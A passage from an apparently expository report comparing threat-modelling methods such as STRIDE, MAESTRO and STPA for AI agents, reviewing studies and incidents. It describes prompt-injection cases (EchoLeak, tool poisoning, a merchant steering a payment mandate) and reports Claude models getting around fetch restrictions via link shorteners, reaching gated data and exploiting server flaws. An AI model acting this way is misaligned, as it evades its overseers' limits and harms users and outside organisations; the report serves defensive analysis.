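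Shostack argues that the main obstacle for teams is too much information. He considers the long resources excellent but better suited to thoroughness than speed, and says a team can't tell from a general list of flaws how its own system will fail. He promises an analysis in under an hour. He also rates MAESTRO, a competing method, as very hard to learn, but this is his own judgment, and he left MAESTRO unevaluated in three of the five columns of his comparison.

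Earlier experiments give him some support. Scandariato and colleagues suspected that the many catalogue entries for denial of service had overwhelmed their students. But denial of service may be harder to analyse, and one team found nearly every threat with the same catalogue. In the air traffic experiment, students with the much longer catalogue did not do significantly worse than the others, but the groups had only four and five pairs, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. These experiments give reason to suspect that long lists overwhelm analysts, but they don't reliably measure how much this affects the analysts' results.

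The developers of longer lists have also tried to reduce the burden. OWASP chose not to follow MAESTRO in its own document, partly because methodologies "can impose cognitive barriers" for newcomers. Its six questions let analysts skip whole groups of threats. Schneider has analysts start with scenarios and use MAESTRO's layers only at the end, to check for omissions. Huang has them rate threats and deal with the worst first, which reduces work on defences but not on elicitation, because analysts must list the threats before rating them.

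agentic-threat-modeling offers a 30-minute version and an AI assistant. The assistant asks about the system, identifies the threats itself and has the user confirm them. This moves the burden from finding threats to checking them, where people also struggle. In Mbaka and Tuma's pilot, students who could ask a language model accepted more fabricated threats than students with no aid.

The right length probably depends on who is using the list. If its entries cover a share c of the real threats, and the analyst recognises a share d of those in the system, then

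recall = c × d

As an invented example, suppose the long list covers 90% of the threats and the short one 60%. A developer who is new to security might recognise 40% of the threats on the long list and 70% of those on the short one, for a recall of 0.36 with the long list and 0.42 with the short one. A specialist who recognises 80% of the threats on either list would reach 0.72 with the long list and 0.48 with the short one. This pattern fits the air traffic experiment, in which a catalogue seemed to help mainly those who already knew about security.

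A company could therefore give its developers the short list and have a specialist go through a long one afterwards. For the office agent, the specialist's review would matter most if the agent keeps notes or works with other agents, because PHANTOM-B has no separate prompt for either, while OWASP has a question for each.

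## Hazard analysis with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes from safety engineering rather than security, where the methods extended for agents originated. Analysts start from the harm and work out what could lead to it, with or without an attacker. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has developed STPA since 2004.

STPA is based on the observation that a system can cause harm even when none of its parts has failed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors in its legs produced a false landing signal when the legs unfolded, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors behaved as expected, but nobody had put that behaviour in the software's requirements, so an engineer checking one part at a time would have found nothing broken.

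### The four steps on the office agent

In the first step, the analyst names the losses, which are outcomes that someone with a stake in the system finds unacceptable. The analyst then names the hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. For the office agent, these might be:

- **Loss 1:** a customer's private data reaches someone else.
- **Loss 2:** a customer loses a parcel or money.
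- **Hazard 1:** a message to one person contains another person's data (loss 1).
- **Hazard 2:** a customer has wrong or missing information about a delivery (loss 2).

Leveson and Thomas advise listing about seven to ten hazards and describing them without their causes. Prompt injection is one of several possible causes rather than a hazard, so it comes up only in the fourth step. An analyst who has never heard of it can therefore still identify hazard 1.

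The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs what. A controller sends control actions (commands) down to what it controls and receives feedback from it. In the office agent's diagram, the staff member is at the top, the agent is in the middle, and the customer's case and the records are at the bottom. The six flows of the data flow diagram become three control actions (the task, the reply and the query) and three kinds of feedback (the report, the customer's e-mail and the records' contents).

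The drawing alone can expose a flaw. Here, the staff member is responsible for the quality of the replies, but their only feedback is the agent's own report.

In the third step, the analyst takes each control action and looks for unsafe control actions, considering four ways in which it could lead to a hazard. Here is the result for "send reply":

| How the action is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
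| Not sent | The agent does not answer a customer who must redirect a parcel today | 2 |
| Sent wrongly | The agent sends a reply that contains a neighbour's address | 1 |
| Sent wrongly | The agent sends a reply with an invented delivery date | 2 |
| Sent at the wrong time | The agent replies before the records have confirmed who the customer is | 1 |
| Stopped too soon | The agent sends the first half of the instructions for collecting a parcel and then stops | 2 |
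| Continued too long | The agent keeps sending updates to a mailbox that now belongs to someone else | 1 |

The invented delivery date, which STRIDE does not cover, clearly fits in this table. Three control actions and four types give the analyst 12 combinations to consider.

In the fourth step, the analyst works out loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur or why a safe one might not take effect. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) counts four kinds of scenario for each unsafe control action. The office agent would therefore have 48 scenarios if each combination produced one unsafe control action. The paper warns that the number can grow exponentially, but in its own example 20 control actions lead to 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. That is a constant 16 scenarios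 per control action, so the total grows linearly, though it is still a lot of work.

### The agent as a controller

In the data flow diagram, the agent is a process that receives and sends data. In STPA, it is a controller with two parts. Its process model is what it takes to be true about its surroundings, and feedback keeps this up to date. Its control algorithm determines which action it takes. An analyst who wants to know why the agent might send a neighbour's address can look at both parts and at the arrows around them:

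- **Wrong process model.** Two customers share a surname, and the agent has mistaken one for the other.
- **Feedback that works as a command.** The customer's e-mail contains an instruction, and the agent follows it. Only downward arrows are supposed to carry commands, so a prompt injection is an upward arrow with the effect of a downward one.
- **Unsuitable control algorithm.** A badly worded task or a goal left by training leads the agent to answer every question, whatever the cost.
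- **Command not followed.** The staff member forbids the use of other customers' data, and the agent uses it anyway. Leveson and Thomas stress that a control structure "does not assume obedience".

Only the second of these scenarios needs an attacker. With STPA, the analyst can account for harm that starts inside the agent without modeling the agent as an outsider, as STRIDE would require.

However, STPA does not cover everything in STRIDE. A staff member who denies having given the agent a task creates neither hazard. The analyst would find this threat only if the company had named the lack of a reliable record as a loss.

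STPA also has no standard way to record that a controller searches for routes around a constraint. If the company makes the record store refuse queries about other customers, the analyst can mark the unsafe query as dealt with, and none of the four types prompts them to consider what the agent will do after a refusal. The diagram doesn't help much either, because it shows the commands the designers provided for. Logging in with a staff password is not one of the three control actions, so the analyst has no reason to examine it in the third step.

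Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to anticipate unexpected behaviour from every element, but STPA does not prompt them to ask what the attacker's goal is and ask again after adding each constraint. A careful analyst could fill this gap by borrowing the question from van Lamsweerde.

### Comparisons with fault trees and failure mode analysis

Leveson and Thomas say that STPA has been compared with older methods many times, and that each time it found every scenario the older methods found, plus many more, in much less time and for much less money. Published studies report more mixed results.

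*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with two older methods. In fault tree analysis, the analyst works down from an unwanted event to its causes, and in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), up from the ways each component can fail. Twenty-one students at the University of Stuttgart took part, in three groups of seven. Every group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision warning system. They had two hours of training and two hours of work per method, and wrote safety requirements for the software.

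| Average per group | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recall" | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Share of requirement types covered | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Minutes taken | 88 | 94 | 116 |

The "recall" figures for the three methods add up to 1 because the researchers divided each method's number of requirements by the total from all three. That total probably counts shared requirements more than once; otherwise, no two groups found the same requirement on any system. The figures therefore show that groups using STPA wrote down more requirements, but not what share of the real requirements they found. They are not comparable with the recall of the student teams that used STRIDE.

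Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that STPA is the most thorough method but less efficient, because it took longest. However, it produced the most requirements per minute. The STPA groups took about a third longer than the fault tree groups and produced nearly twice as many requirements. They also used almost all of their two hours, so they might have found more with extra time.

The differences in "recall" were statistically significant, but there were only three group reports per method. The methods' figures also have to add up to 1, so a higher share for one means lower shares for the others. The usual significance tests assume independent results, so the p-values are hard to trust.

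In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) compared the hazards each method found in a system that warns drivers of a collision and brakes if they don't react. One researcher applied STPA, and another then applied FMEA. STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21, and the researchers report that 13 were the same.

Their matching table gives a slightly different count. Two of the STPA hazards are broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each, so 11 STPA hazards correspond to 13 FMEA hazards. The table has 30 distinct hazards, of which both methods found 11, STPA alone found 11 and FMEA alone found 8. This gives an agreement of 11/30, or 0.37, close to the agreement of 0.24 to 0.32 between the security teams at the vehicle companies.

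The eight hazards that only FMEA found contradict the claim that STPA always finds everything the older methods find. But each method had only one analyst, so the difference in results may be due to the analysts as much as the methods. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of experience in industry, while the STPA analyst had at most five years in the field.

Sulaman and colleagues compared two safety methods, FMEA and STPA, but one of the hazards found with FMEA was a security threat, in which an attacker pretends to be a measuring device. It was among the eight hazards missing from the STPA results. One hazard is weak evidence about how well STPA finds security threats, but its absence fits the way the method works, since attackers appear in an STPA analysis only if the analyst thinks of them as a cause.

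STPA did better in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, a comparison by McCormack, Read and Hulme. Four analysts each applied one of four methods to an invented workplace, and the researchers scored the results against a benchmark analysis. STPA had the highest hit rate (recall) and the second lowest false alarm rate. This study too had only one analyst per method.

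### How far STPA analysts agree

Two STPA analysts can produce different results as early as the second step, when they model the control structure. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that control structures vary with the analyst's perspective and that the rest of the analysis depends on them. For the office agent, one analyst might put the customer at the bottom, as part of what the agent controls. Another might put the customer at the top, next to the staff member, because customers also make requests that the agent carries out. Only the second analyst would examine the customer's e-mail as a control action.

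The researchers found that fixed steps for drawing the diagram helped them, and they expect a set list of cases to make results more repeatable, but they did not test this with separate analysts. When the same people have applied STPA on two occasions, their results have been only weakly to moderately stable.

Researchers have measured agreement between analysts using a related method, Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST), which applies STPA's control-loop model to past accidents. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), 30 safety practitioners used CAST and two other methods to analyze a fatal collision between an Uber self-driving car and a pedestrian. Among the ten practitioners compared with one another, agreement was significantly higher with CAST than with the other methods, but the correlations were still only weak to moderate. An earlier study of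 a ferry disaster found 65% overlap between analysts using CAST and 38% with one of the other two methods.

The practitioners in the collision study received a finished control structure and a list of 17 contributing factors, and only had to assign the factors to types of failure. STPA analysts who draw their own control structures and find their own scenarios would probably agree with each other less.

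### STPA on AI systems

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) recommends STPA to companies that build the most capable AI models. Their safety frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions, but describe no structured way of finding hazards. In STPA, a controller can be a person, a team, a program or an agent, so one diagram can cover a company's staff as well as its software. Mylius claims that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss, and suggests using it to check the coverage of other safety measures. Measuring any such advantage would require a second team to analyse the same system without STPA.

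Mylius also cites a pilot of STPA at Google that examined the reliability of its services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. The analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if they had done it at the outset. Unlike the experiments, the pilot connects STPA to real incidents, but the claim that it would have prevented them is a judgment made in hindsight.

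In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) tried a modified STPA on a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails. With help from GPT-4o, they listed 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Going from losses to hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. They had not expected some of the hazards, such as recommending trails in dangerous conditions. Other entries described missing features, such as a central dashboard. Even the merged list is five times as long as the maximum Leveson and Thomas suggest.

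The example is an illustration with no comparison group. It is also of little use for understanding agents that pursue goals, because Hong and colleagues treat the language model as an unreliable component that may ignore instructions or invent facts. In the control action they work through, the data scientists change the model or its prompts.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha et al., 2026) applies STPA to a program that itself uses language models to carry out STPA. The paper identifies problems such as an unlogged model call, a report that goes out with unresolved errors, and a doctored system description that steers the analysis. The last resembles a prompt injection, so analysts can find security threats with STPA when they consider where a controller's information comes from.

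### Language models as STPA analysts

The third step of STPA is repetitive, so it is an obvious task for a language model. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), two experienced analysts judged a model's answers for a simple water heater. According to Raeisdanaei and colleagues, early evaluations of this kind found that about half or less of the output was correct.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues reported much better results with GPT-4o. They gave it the handbook's diagram of an aircraft braking system and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions and 49 of the scenarios to be both correct and useful.

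The second figure is too high. The prompt included hazards from unrelated systems in the handbook, and the judges marked all 22 scenarios about those hazards as correct and useful. One described a satellite failing to collect scientific data, although the system being analyzed was an aircraft's brakes. Counting these 22 as wrong lowers the score from 49 to 27 out of 50, or 54%. The handbook is also public, so the model may have seen its worked examples in training. Because the judges marked only the scenarios the model produced, the test measured precision but not recall.

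The program by Tetteh and colleagues leaves less to the model by creating an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type. The model must fill each slot or justify leaving it out, so a skipped combination would be visible, unlike in STRIDE-GPT's quick mode. However, the slots don't guarantee good answers, and they cover only the control actions that the model put in the diagram.

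The program produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system when run with models from five companies. That range reflects differences between systems as well as between models, so it doesn't measure how well the models agree. Tetteh and colleagues compared models directly and found that the result depended heavily on how they matched entries. Their first version compared labels and reported total disagreement when two models used different names for the same controller. Matching by shared words solved that problem, but its match rates for losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints were still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than those from matching by meaning. Word matching would count "agent reveals neighbour's address" and "customer receives someone else's personal data" as two different findings.

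## Tests of the methods on agentic systems

Most of the evidence for the agent extensions comes from their developers' own worked examples. A few studies, most of them from 2026, compare a method's results on an agentic system with an outside reference, such as another method's list of threats, a public list of risks or a working attack.

### A payment protocol for shopping agents

Google's Agent Payments Protocol lets a shopping agent pay on a person's behalf, using signed records, called mandates, of what the person has authorised. The person can approve each purchase. Since version 0.2, released in April 2026, they can instead sign a mandate with limits and let the agent shop alone. A valid signature shows that the mandate hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that it matches what the person wanted.

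Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, demonstrate the gap with a user who asks for one camera at no more than $50:

1. An update has loosened the instructions of the sub-agent that compares mandates with the user's request.
2. A dishonest merchant's catalogue claims that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80.
3. The merchant's pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee, so the agent drafts a mandate with an $80 ceiling and no limit on who may collect the money.
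4. The sub-agent raises no warning, the user accepts the merchant's explanation and approves, and the merchant charges $80.

To find such threats, the researchers applied MAESTRO, the seven-layer framework, to five ways of deploying the protocol, from one shopping agent dealing with one merchant agent to a marketplace with many sellers. They catalogued 48 threats.

They then ran STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to list STRIDE threats, once for each deployment. The five runs produced 124 entries. A second language model compared each of the 48 threats with all the entries. A full match had to cover the affected component, the failure, its effect and the relevant conditions. A partial match covered the failure and its effect but lacked some protocol-specific detail.

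| Family of threats | Example | Full match | Partial match | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | A marketplace's name hides the seller who is responsible | 2 | 1 | 4 | 57% |
| Semantic manipulation | A merchant's text leads the agent to draft the wrong mandate | 4 | 2 | 4 | 40% |
| State binding | Someone uses the same mandate twice | 3 | 3 | 3 | 33% |
| Supply chain and trust roots | The agent connects to a look-alike merchant | 5 | 4 | 4 | 31% |
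| Authority spoofing | Someone signs with a stolen key | 5 | 3 | 1 | 11% |
| Total | | 19 | 13 | 16 | 33% |

STRIDE-GPT's recall was 32/48 = 0.67 with partial matches and 19/48 = 0.40 without them. Students using STRIDE reached 0.36 to 0.62, but the figures are not comparable because STRIDE-GPT's pools five runs and uses a different kind of reference list. All 124 entries from the runs matched something in the catalogue, so they added no new threats.

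The accountability result is surprising, since repudiation is one of the six STRIDE types. Repudiation mainly prompts an analyst to ask whether someone could deny an action, but several of the accountability threats depend on how payment disputes work. For example, a required deletion of personal data can also destroy evidence. Semantic manipulation is hard to find because every component can work as designed while the mandate no longer matches what the user asked for. The families are small, though, so one more match would have lowered the share of accountability threats missed from 57% to 43%.

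### How the researchers checked the misses

Two outside annotators, each with five years of experience in cybersecurity, judged whether each of the 16 missed threats was valid and distinct from the threats STRIDE-GPT had matched. One accepted all 16. The other accepted all but one, which seemed to them to overlap with a matched threat, but the two then agreed to count it as distinct.

The two annotators agreed on 15 of 16 threats (94%), but Cohen's kappa is 0 because one of them accepted every threat, which makes the agreement expected by chance 15/16 as well. This doesn't mean the annotators judged badly, but their answers were too uniform to show whether they would have rejected an invalid threat. Mixing in a few invented threats, as Mbaka and Tuma did in their pilot, would have tested that.

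The annotators also could not check whether the runs had really missed the 16 threats, because they received the catalogue and the protocol's documentation but not STRIDE-GPT's entries. Aviv and colleagues checked the 32 matches and downgraded one from full to partial, but they did not check the misses. Their check could remove false matches but not add overlooked ones, so the recall of 0.67 may be too low.

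The figure could also be too high because STRIDE-GPT received the same description of the protocol's stages and security properties that the researchers had used for their catalogue. The comparison used only one run per deployment, so it doesn't show how much a second run would have differed.

The researchers wrote the catalogue themselves, so a threat that both they and STRIDE-GPT overlooked does not appear anywhere. The lack of new threats is only weak evidence that the catalogue is complete. An entry counted as matched if it supported any of the 48 threats, even partly or together with other entries, and under that rule most entries will match a broad catalogue.

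The results also don't show that MAESTRO is better than STRIDE, because researchers who had studied the protocol closely applied MAESTRO, while a program applied STRIDE with one attempt at each deployment. The same researchers might have found most of the 48 threats with STRIDE if they had spent as much time on it. They also considered including STRIDE-AI and ASTRIDE in the comparison but found no public materials for reproducing those analyses.

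### Attacks that worked

The evidence is stronger for eight of the 48 threats, which Aviv and colleagues rated as high risk and used in five working attacks. They attacked a test system of their own because no complete public deployment of the protocol existed. The counts by family don't show how many of these eight threats STRIDE-GPT missed, which would be more useful to know than its overall recall.

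The researchers also wrote a scanner that checks an implementation for the threats in the catalogue. In tests on four of the deployments, it detected 14 of 18 planted threats. It missed four of the nine cases of semantic manipulation and caught all nine of the other threats. This makes it less likely that STRIDE-GPT's difficulty with semantic manipulation was due to chance in a single run. However, the same team built the catalogue, the test system and the scanner.

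The protocol's specification treats every agent as a potential attacker, but the catalogue's four threat actors are the user, the merchant, the developer or operator, and an outsider. The catalogue describes agents as "surfaces" through which these actors cause harm, and it assigns intent only to the actors. One of the 48 threats, however, seems to need no attacker. The shopping agent fills in missing limits itself instead of asking the user, which makes the mandate too broad. An analyst can record this harm in the catalogue's format, but not what the agent was trying to achieve.

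### Agreement on ratings, not on lists

Aviv and colleagues tested agreement between people only for severity ratings. One rater had scored all the threats with AIVSS, which averages two scores out of 10: a standard severity score for software flaws and a sum of ten agent-related factors such as autonomy and memory. The first threat in the catalogue, for example, scored 8.3 and 6.5, which average 7.4. The rater multiplied this by 0.97, the factor for threats that have been demonstrated but have no known real attack. The result was 7.2, just inside the High band, which starts at 7.0.

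Eight other people from universities and industry then rated 15 threats each. Their answers led to the same severity band as the original rating in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%).

Wide bands make agreement easier. The Medium band runs from 4.0 to 6.9, which corresponds to a total of 8.2 to 14.3 out of 20 for the two component scores, so two raters could differ by six points and still choose the same band. But the researchers deliberately included threats close to the High threshold, where small differences in score can change the band. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance, was 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98. This is fairly good evidence that people given the same threat and scoring rules will rate its severity similarly.

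The raters received a finished list of threats, and the questionnaire specified which deployment to consider. No second team was asked to analyse the protocol from scratch, so it is unknown whether other people using MAESTRO would list the same 48 threats. At an agreement of 0.3, about the level at the vehicle companies, two teams that each listed 48 threats would have only about 22 in common, even if they agreed almost perfectly on how serious those 22 were.

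### Three methods at a small company

Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, tried three methods on a system that resembles the office agent. A small German company uses the system to read customers' e-mails and attachments and to write market reports for them. The researchers concentrated on the four processes that use language models and on the data flowing in and out of those processes.

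They chose three methods made for systems with AI components:

- The AI-as-a-Service framework lists STRIDE threats for four groups of assets: data, models, the environment and processes.
- ADMIn starts from known attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI is a software tool. The analyst adds AI assets such as prompts to a DFD, and the tool helps to find threats using public catalogues.

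The researchers compared the results with the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of risks for language models that is separate from OWASP's lists for agents. One of the ten risks did not apply to this system.

| OWASP risk | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
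| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Unbounded consumption (overloading the model) | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Improper output handling | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| System prompt leakage | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |

ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI each covered four of the nine risks, and the AI-as-a-Service framework covered three. Together, the three methods covered no risks beyond ADMIn's four. None of the methods covered excessive agency, which means giving a model more freedom or more permissions than its job requires. Of the nine risks, this is the closest to an agent causing harm without an attacker.

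These results depend partly on how the researchers matched threats to risks, because they left a risk blank whenever the match was unclear. For example, the AI-as-a-Service framework includes evasion attacks, in which someone manipulates outside input to change a model's behaviour or get around the intended processing. That description is close to prompt injection, so less strict matching might have counted it.

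A blank also doesn't prove that the method missed a flaw in the company's system, because the OWASP list describes language model applications in general. The researchers did the analyses themselves, one per method. They did not try plain STRIDE, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the AI-specific methods added. All three methods date from 2024, before the extensions for agents appeared.

### What the developers thought

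Seven members of the company's development team read a report on the methods and their results, then rated each method on seven aspects. They gave ThreatFinderAI the highest average on all seven. All three methods scored lowest on finding threats that involve people as well as technology.

They named prompt injection, data poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information as the most valuable findings. One wrote, "Prompt injection was a real eye-opener." To adopt such a method, they wanted templates, a short training session and a link to their task-tracking system.

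The developers' ratings don't match the coverage results well. They rated the AI-as-a-Service framework above ADMIn for finding important threats and for revealing threats they would otherwise have missed, although only ADMIn had found prompt injection. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest that ADMIn's focus on models was less relevant to a company that buys its models from others. The developers hadn't used any of the methods, so their answers about effort are predictions. In the air traffic experiment, people's opinions of a catalogue were also a poor guide to how much it had helped them.

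### Other outside checks

Several researchers have taken a threat from their own list and shown that it works. For example, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) applies STRIDE to find threats to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and DREAD to rate them. The highest ratings went to weaknesses in the client, the program that runs the agent. The researchers therefore tested major clients for tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description.

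Zambare, Thanikella and Liu did the same with MAESTRO in *Securing Agentic AI: Threat Modeling and Risk Analysis for Network Monitoring Agentic AI System*. They built an agent that watches network traffic, listed ten classes of threat, and carried out two attacks. Replaying old traffic overloaded the agent, and altering its log of past events corrupted its memory. The researchers conclude that the results confirm MAESTRO's practical value. The attacks confirm two threats but, like the STRIDE-AI chatbot test, cannot reveal any that the list omits.

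*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a health-care company's check of its own agents in real use. The researchers based their threat model on attacks that others had documented and on US rules for health data. The first of its six areas of risk was exposed credentials. They found one agent with 12 access keys in a settings file and another whose stored credentials any program on the machine could read. This is good evidence that exposed credentials were a real problem at the company, but it shows the value of starting from known attacks more than the value of any elicitation method.

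The assumptions behind an analysis need checking too. In *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, Nagaraja and Bahsi applied STRIDE per element to a system that answers patients' questions. They assumed that the model's outputs were trustworthy, so they left out over-reliance on the model, which is one of the most obvious ways a patient could be harmed by a system that gives medical advice.

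### Scoring frameworks on paper

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* checks 16 security frameworks against a list of 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's agentic guidance had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. The frameworks were weakest on non-determinism, where the same input can lead to different actions.

The percentage probably overstates coverage. The researchers used a three-point scale, apparently from 1 to 3. If they divided the average score by 3, a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%. On a scale where no coverage counts as 0%, OWASP's result would be about 48%. This would explain why the researchers say that no framework covers most of the threats in any category.

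Frameworks that concentrate on well-known risks were bound to score badly because the reference list was biased against them. A language model drafted about 1,700 candidate threats, with instructions to explain how each differed from those in existing publications, including several by NIST. An expert then reviewed the candidates, and the researchers organised them into the 193.

Such a comparison also estimates only a list's coverage (c in the earlier formula recall = c × d), not what share of the listed threats an analyst would recognise in a particular system.

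### Planted flaws in agents' code

A reference list that does not come from any framework would make a stronger test. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* used applications with deliberate flaws for this purpose, but only one of them had an AI feature.

In *ACaM*, Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026) created agents suitable for testing threat modeling methods, although they used them to test a program that analyses code. They altered ten real agents to make 14 versions, each with one or two hidden leaks, and left the tools' descriptions unchanged. In the simplest kind of leak, a tool described as providing a weather forecast also sends out a secret password. In a harder kind, one tool stores a password in shared memory and another, harmless by itself, sends the contents of that memory to an outside service.

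An analyst who draws a diagram from the tools' descriptions is unlikely to notice either leak. Earlier studies found that 10% to 13% of tools differ from their descriptions. Santra and colleagues say that STRIDE GPT has the same weakness because it never reads the code. This is true when it works from a written description, but its 2026 command-line version can also read code.

The researchers did not try STRIDE, MAESTRO or STRIDE-GPT on the altered agents. Testing them would be useful because the researchers know exactly where each leak is, and no one would have to decide whether a leak is plausible. However, the test would measure recall only for leaks of secrets, not for badly worded tasks or unintended goals.

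### Incidents with and without an attacker

Real incidents provide another check, since an analyst would want to have foreseen them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of incident involving its Claude models:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
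- getting around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. At least the last two kinds of case fit the definition of a goal-directed component, because the model found another route when one was closed. These cases show that this behaviour occurs outside thought experiments, but not how often. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This closed all web routes at once, including any Claude had not yet tried.

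More serious incidents had occurred in cybersecurity exercises, where Claude models took offensive actions against real systems. In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic reported that the models pursued no aim beyond solving the exercises, and that in some cases they tried to stop the task. An STPA analyst might first suspect a wrong process model, meaning that Claude mistook the real world for a simulation. This cannot be the whole explanation, because one model still took offensive actions when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

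EchoLeak is a prompt injection attack on Microsoft's Copilot. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written e-mail could make the assistant send out private data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classifies the attack as a demonstration because nobody has documented harm to a customer.

Their registry contains 487 public records of incidents and demonstrated weaknesses. In 81 of them, a system based on generative AI took an action and someone suffered real harm. No attacker was involved in 34 of those (42%). The share among all such harm may differ, because the registry contains only what people noticed and published. Its compilers also work for a company that sells security for agents. Still, the records show that an analyst who looks only for attackers will miss a kind of harm that has already happened many times.

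### Which methods would have raised these incidents

The table below compares three of these events with the questions and lists in each method. It is an interpretation made after the events, not a test result. "Yes" means the method points to that kind of event even if the analyst has not thought of it.

| Method | An e-mail makes an assistant leak data | An agent gets around a restriction | An agent submits a form it should not |
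|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | If the analyst knows that text can act as an instruction | If the analyst treats the agent as an attacker | No clear prompt |
| Attack tree | If the analyst thinks of this branch | If the analyst treats the agent as an attacker | If the analyst puts this event at the root |
| OWASP's top ten for agents | Yes, goal hijacking | Yes, rogue agents | Yes, tool misuse |
| MAESTRO | Yes, attacks on the agent and its filters | Partly, since the analyst writes down the agent's goals | Partly, for the same reason |
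| PHANTOM-B | Yes, prompt injection | Partly, since the analyst asks whether the company expects the agent to obey | Yes, over-reliance |
| Schneider's scenarios | Yes, the hijacked agent | Yes, the rogue agent | Partly, since the format suggests an agent that wants the harm |
| STPA | If the analyst thinks of it as a cause | If the workaround is one of the commands in the diagram | Yes, a command sent wrongly |

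The prompt injection is the easiest threat to find with the newer methods, since all of them name it or something close to it. The workaround is harder to find because, even where a list has an entry for rogue agents, the analyst still has to work out which restriction the agent might get around and how. A company could therefore have "rogue agents" on its list and still not foresee an agent using a link-shortening service to get around a restriction.

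The websites in Anthropic's report also belonged to other organisations. In a data flow diagram of the agent, such a site would be an external entity, so STRIDE per element leads the analyst to ask only about spoofing and repudiation. The method applies elevation of privilege only to processes, so it doesn't prompt the analyst to ask whether the agent could run commands on someone else's server. STPA handles this better if the analyst includes harm to outsiders among the losses in the first step.

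Hindsight makes these matches look easier than they would have been. "Tool misuse" seems an obvious label for a wrongly submitted form after the event, but it covers so many possible events that an analyst might never have thought of that one. Kumar and colleagues gave at least one of OWASP's ten labels to each of the 451 records within the list's scope. They chose the labels after the events and extended some with automatic rules, so this result shows that the categories are broad, not that people using them would have predicted the incidents.

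OWASP's top ten, PHANTOM-B and Schneider's method all appeared after the Copilot attack became public, so they cannot count as having predicted it. OWASP's list appeared about ten months before Anthropic disclosed its incidents. To test whether it would have helped, researchers could give an affected system's pre-incident design to analysts who had not heard of the incident, and compare how many listed it with and without the OWASP list.
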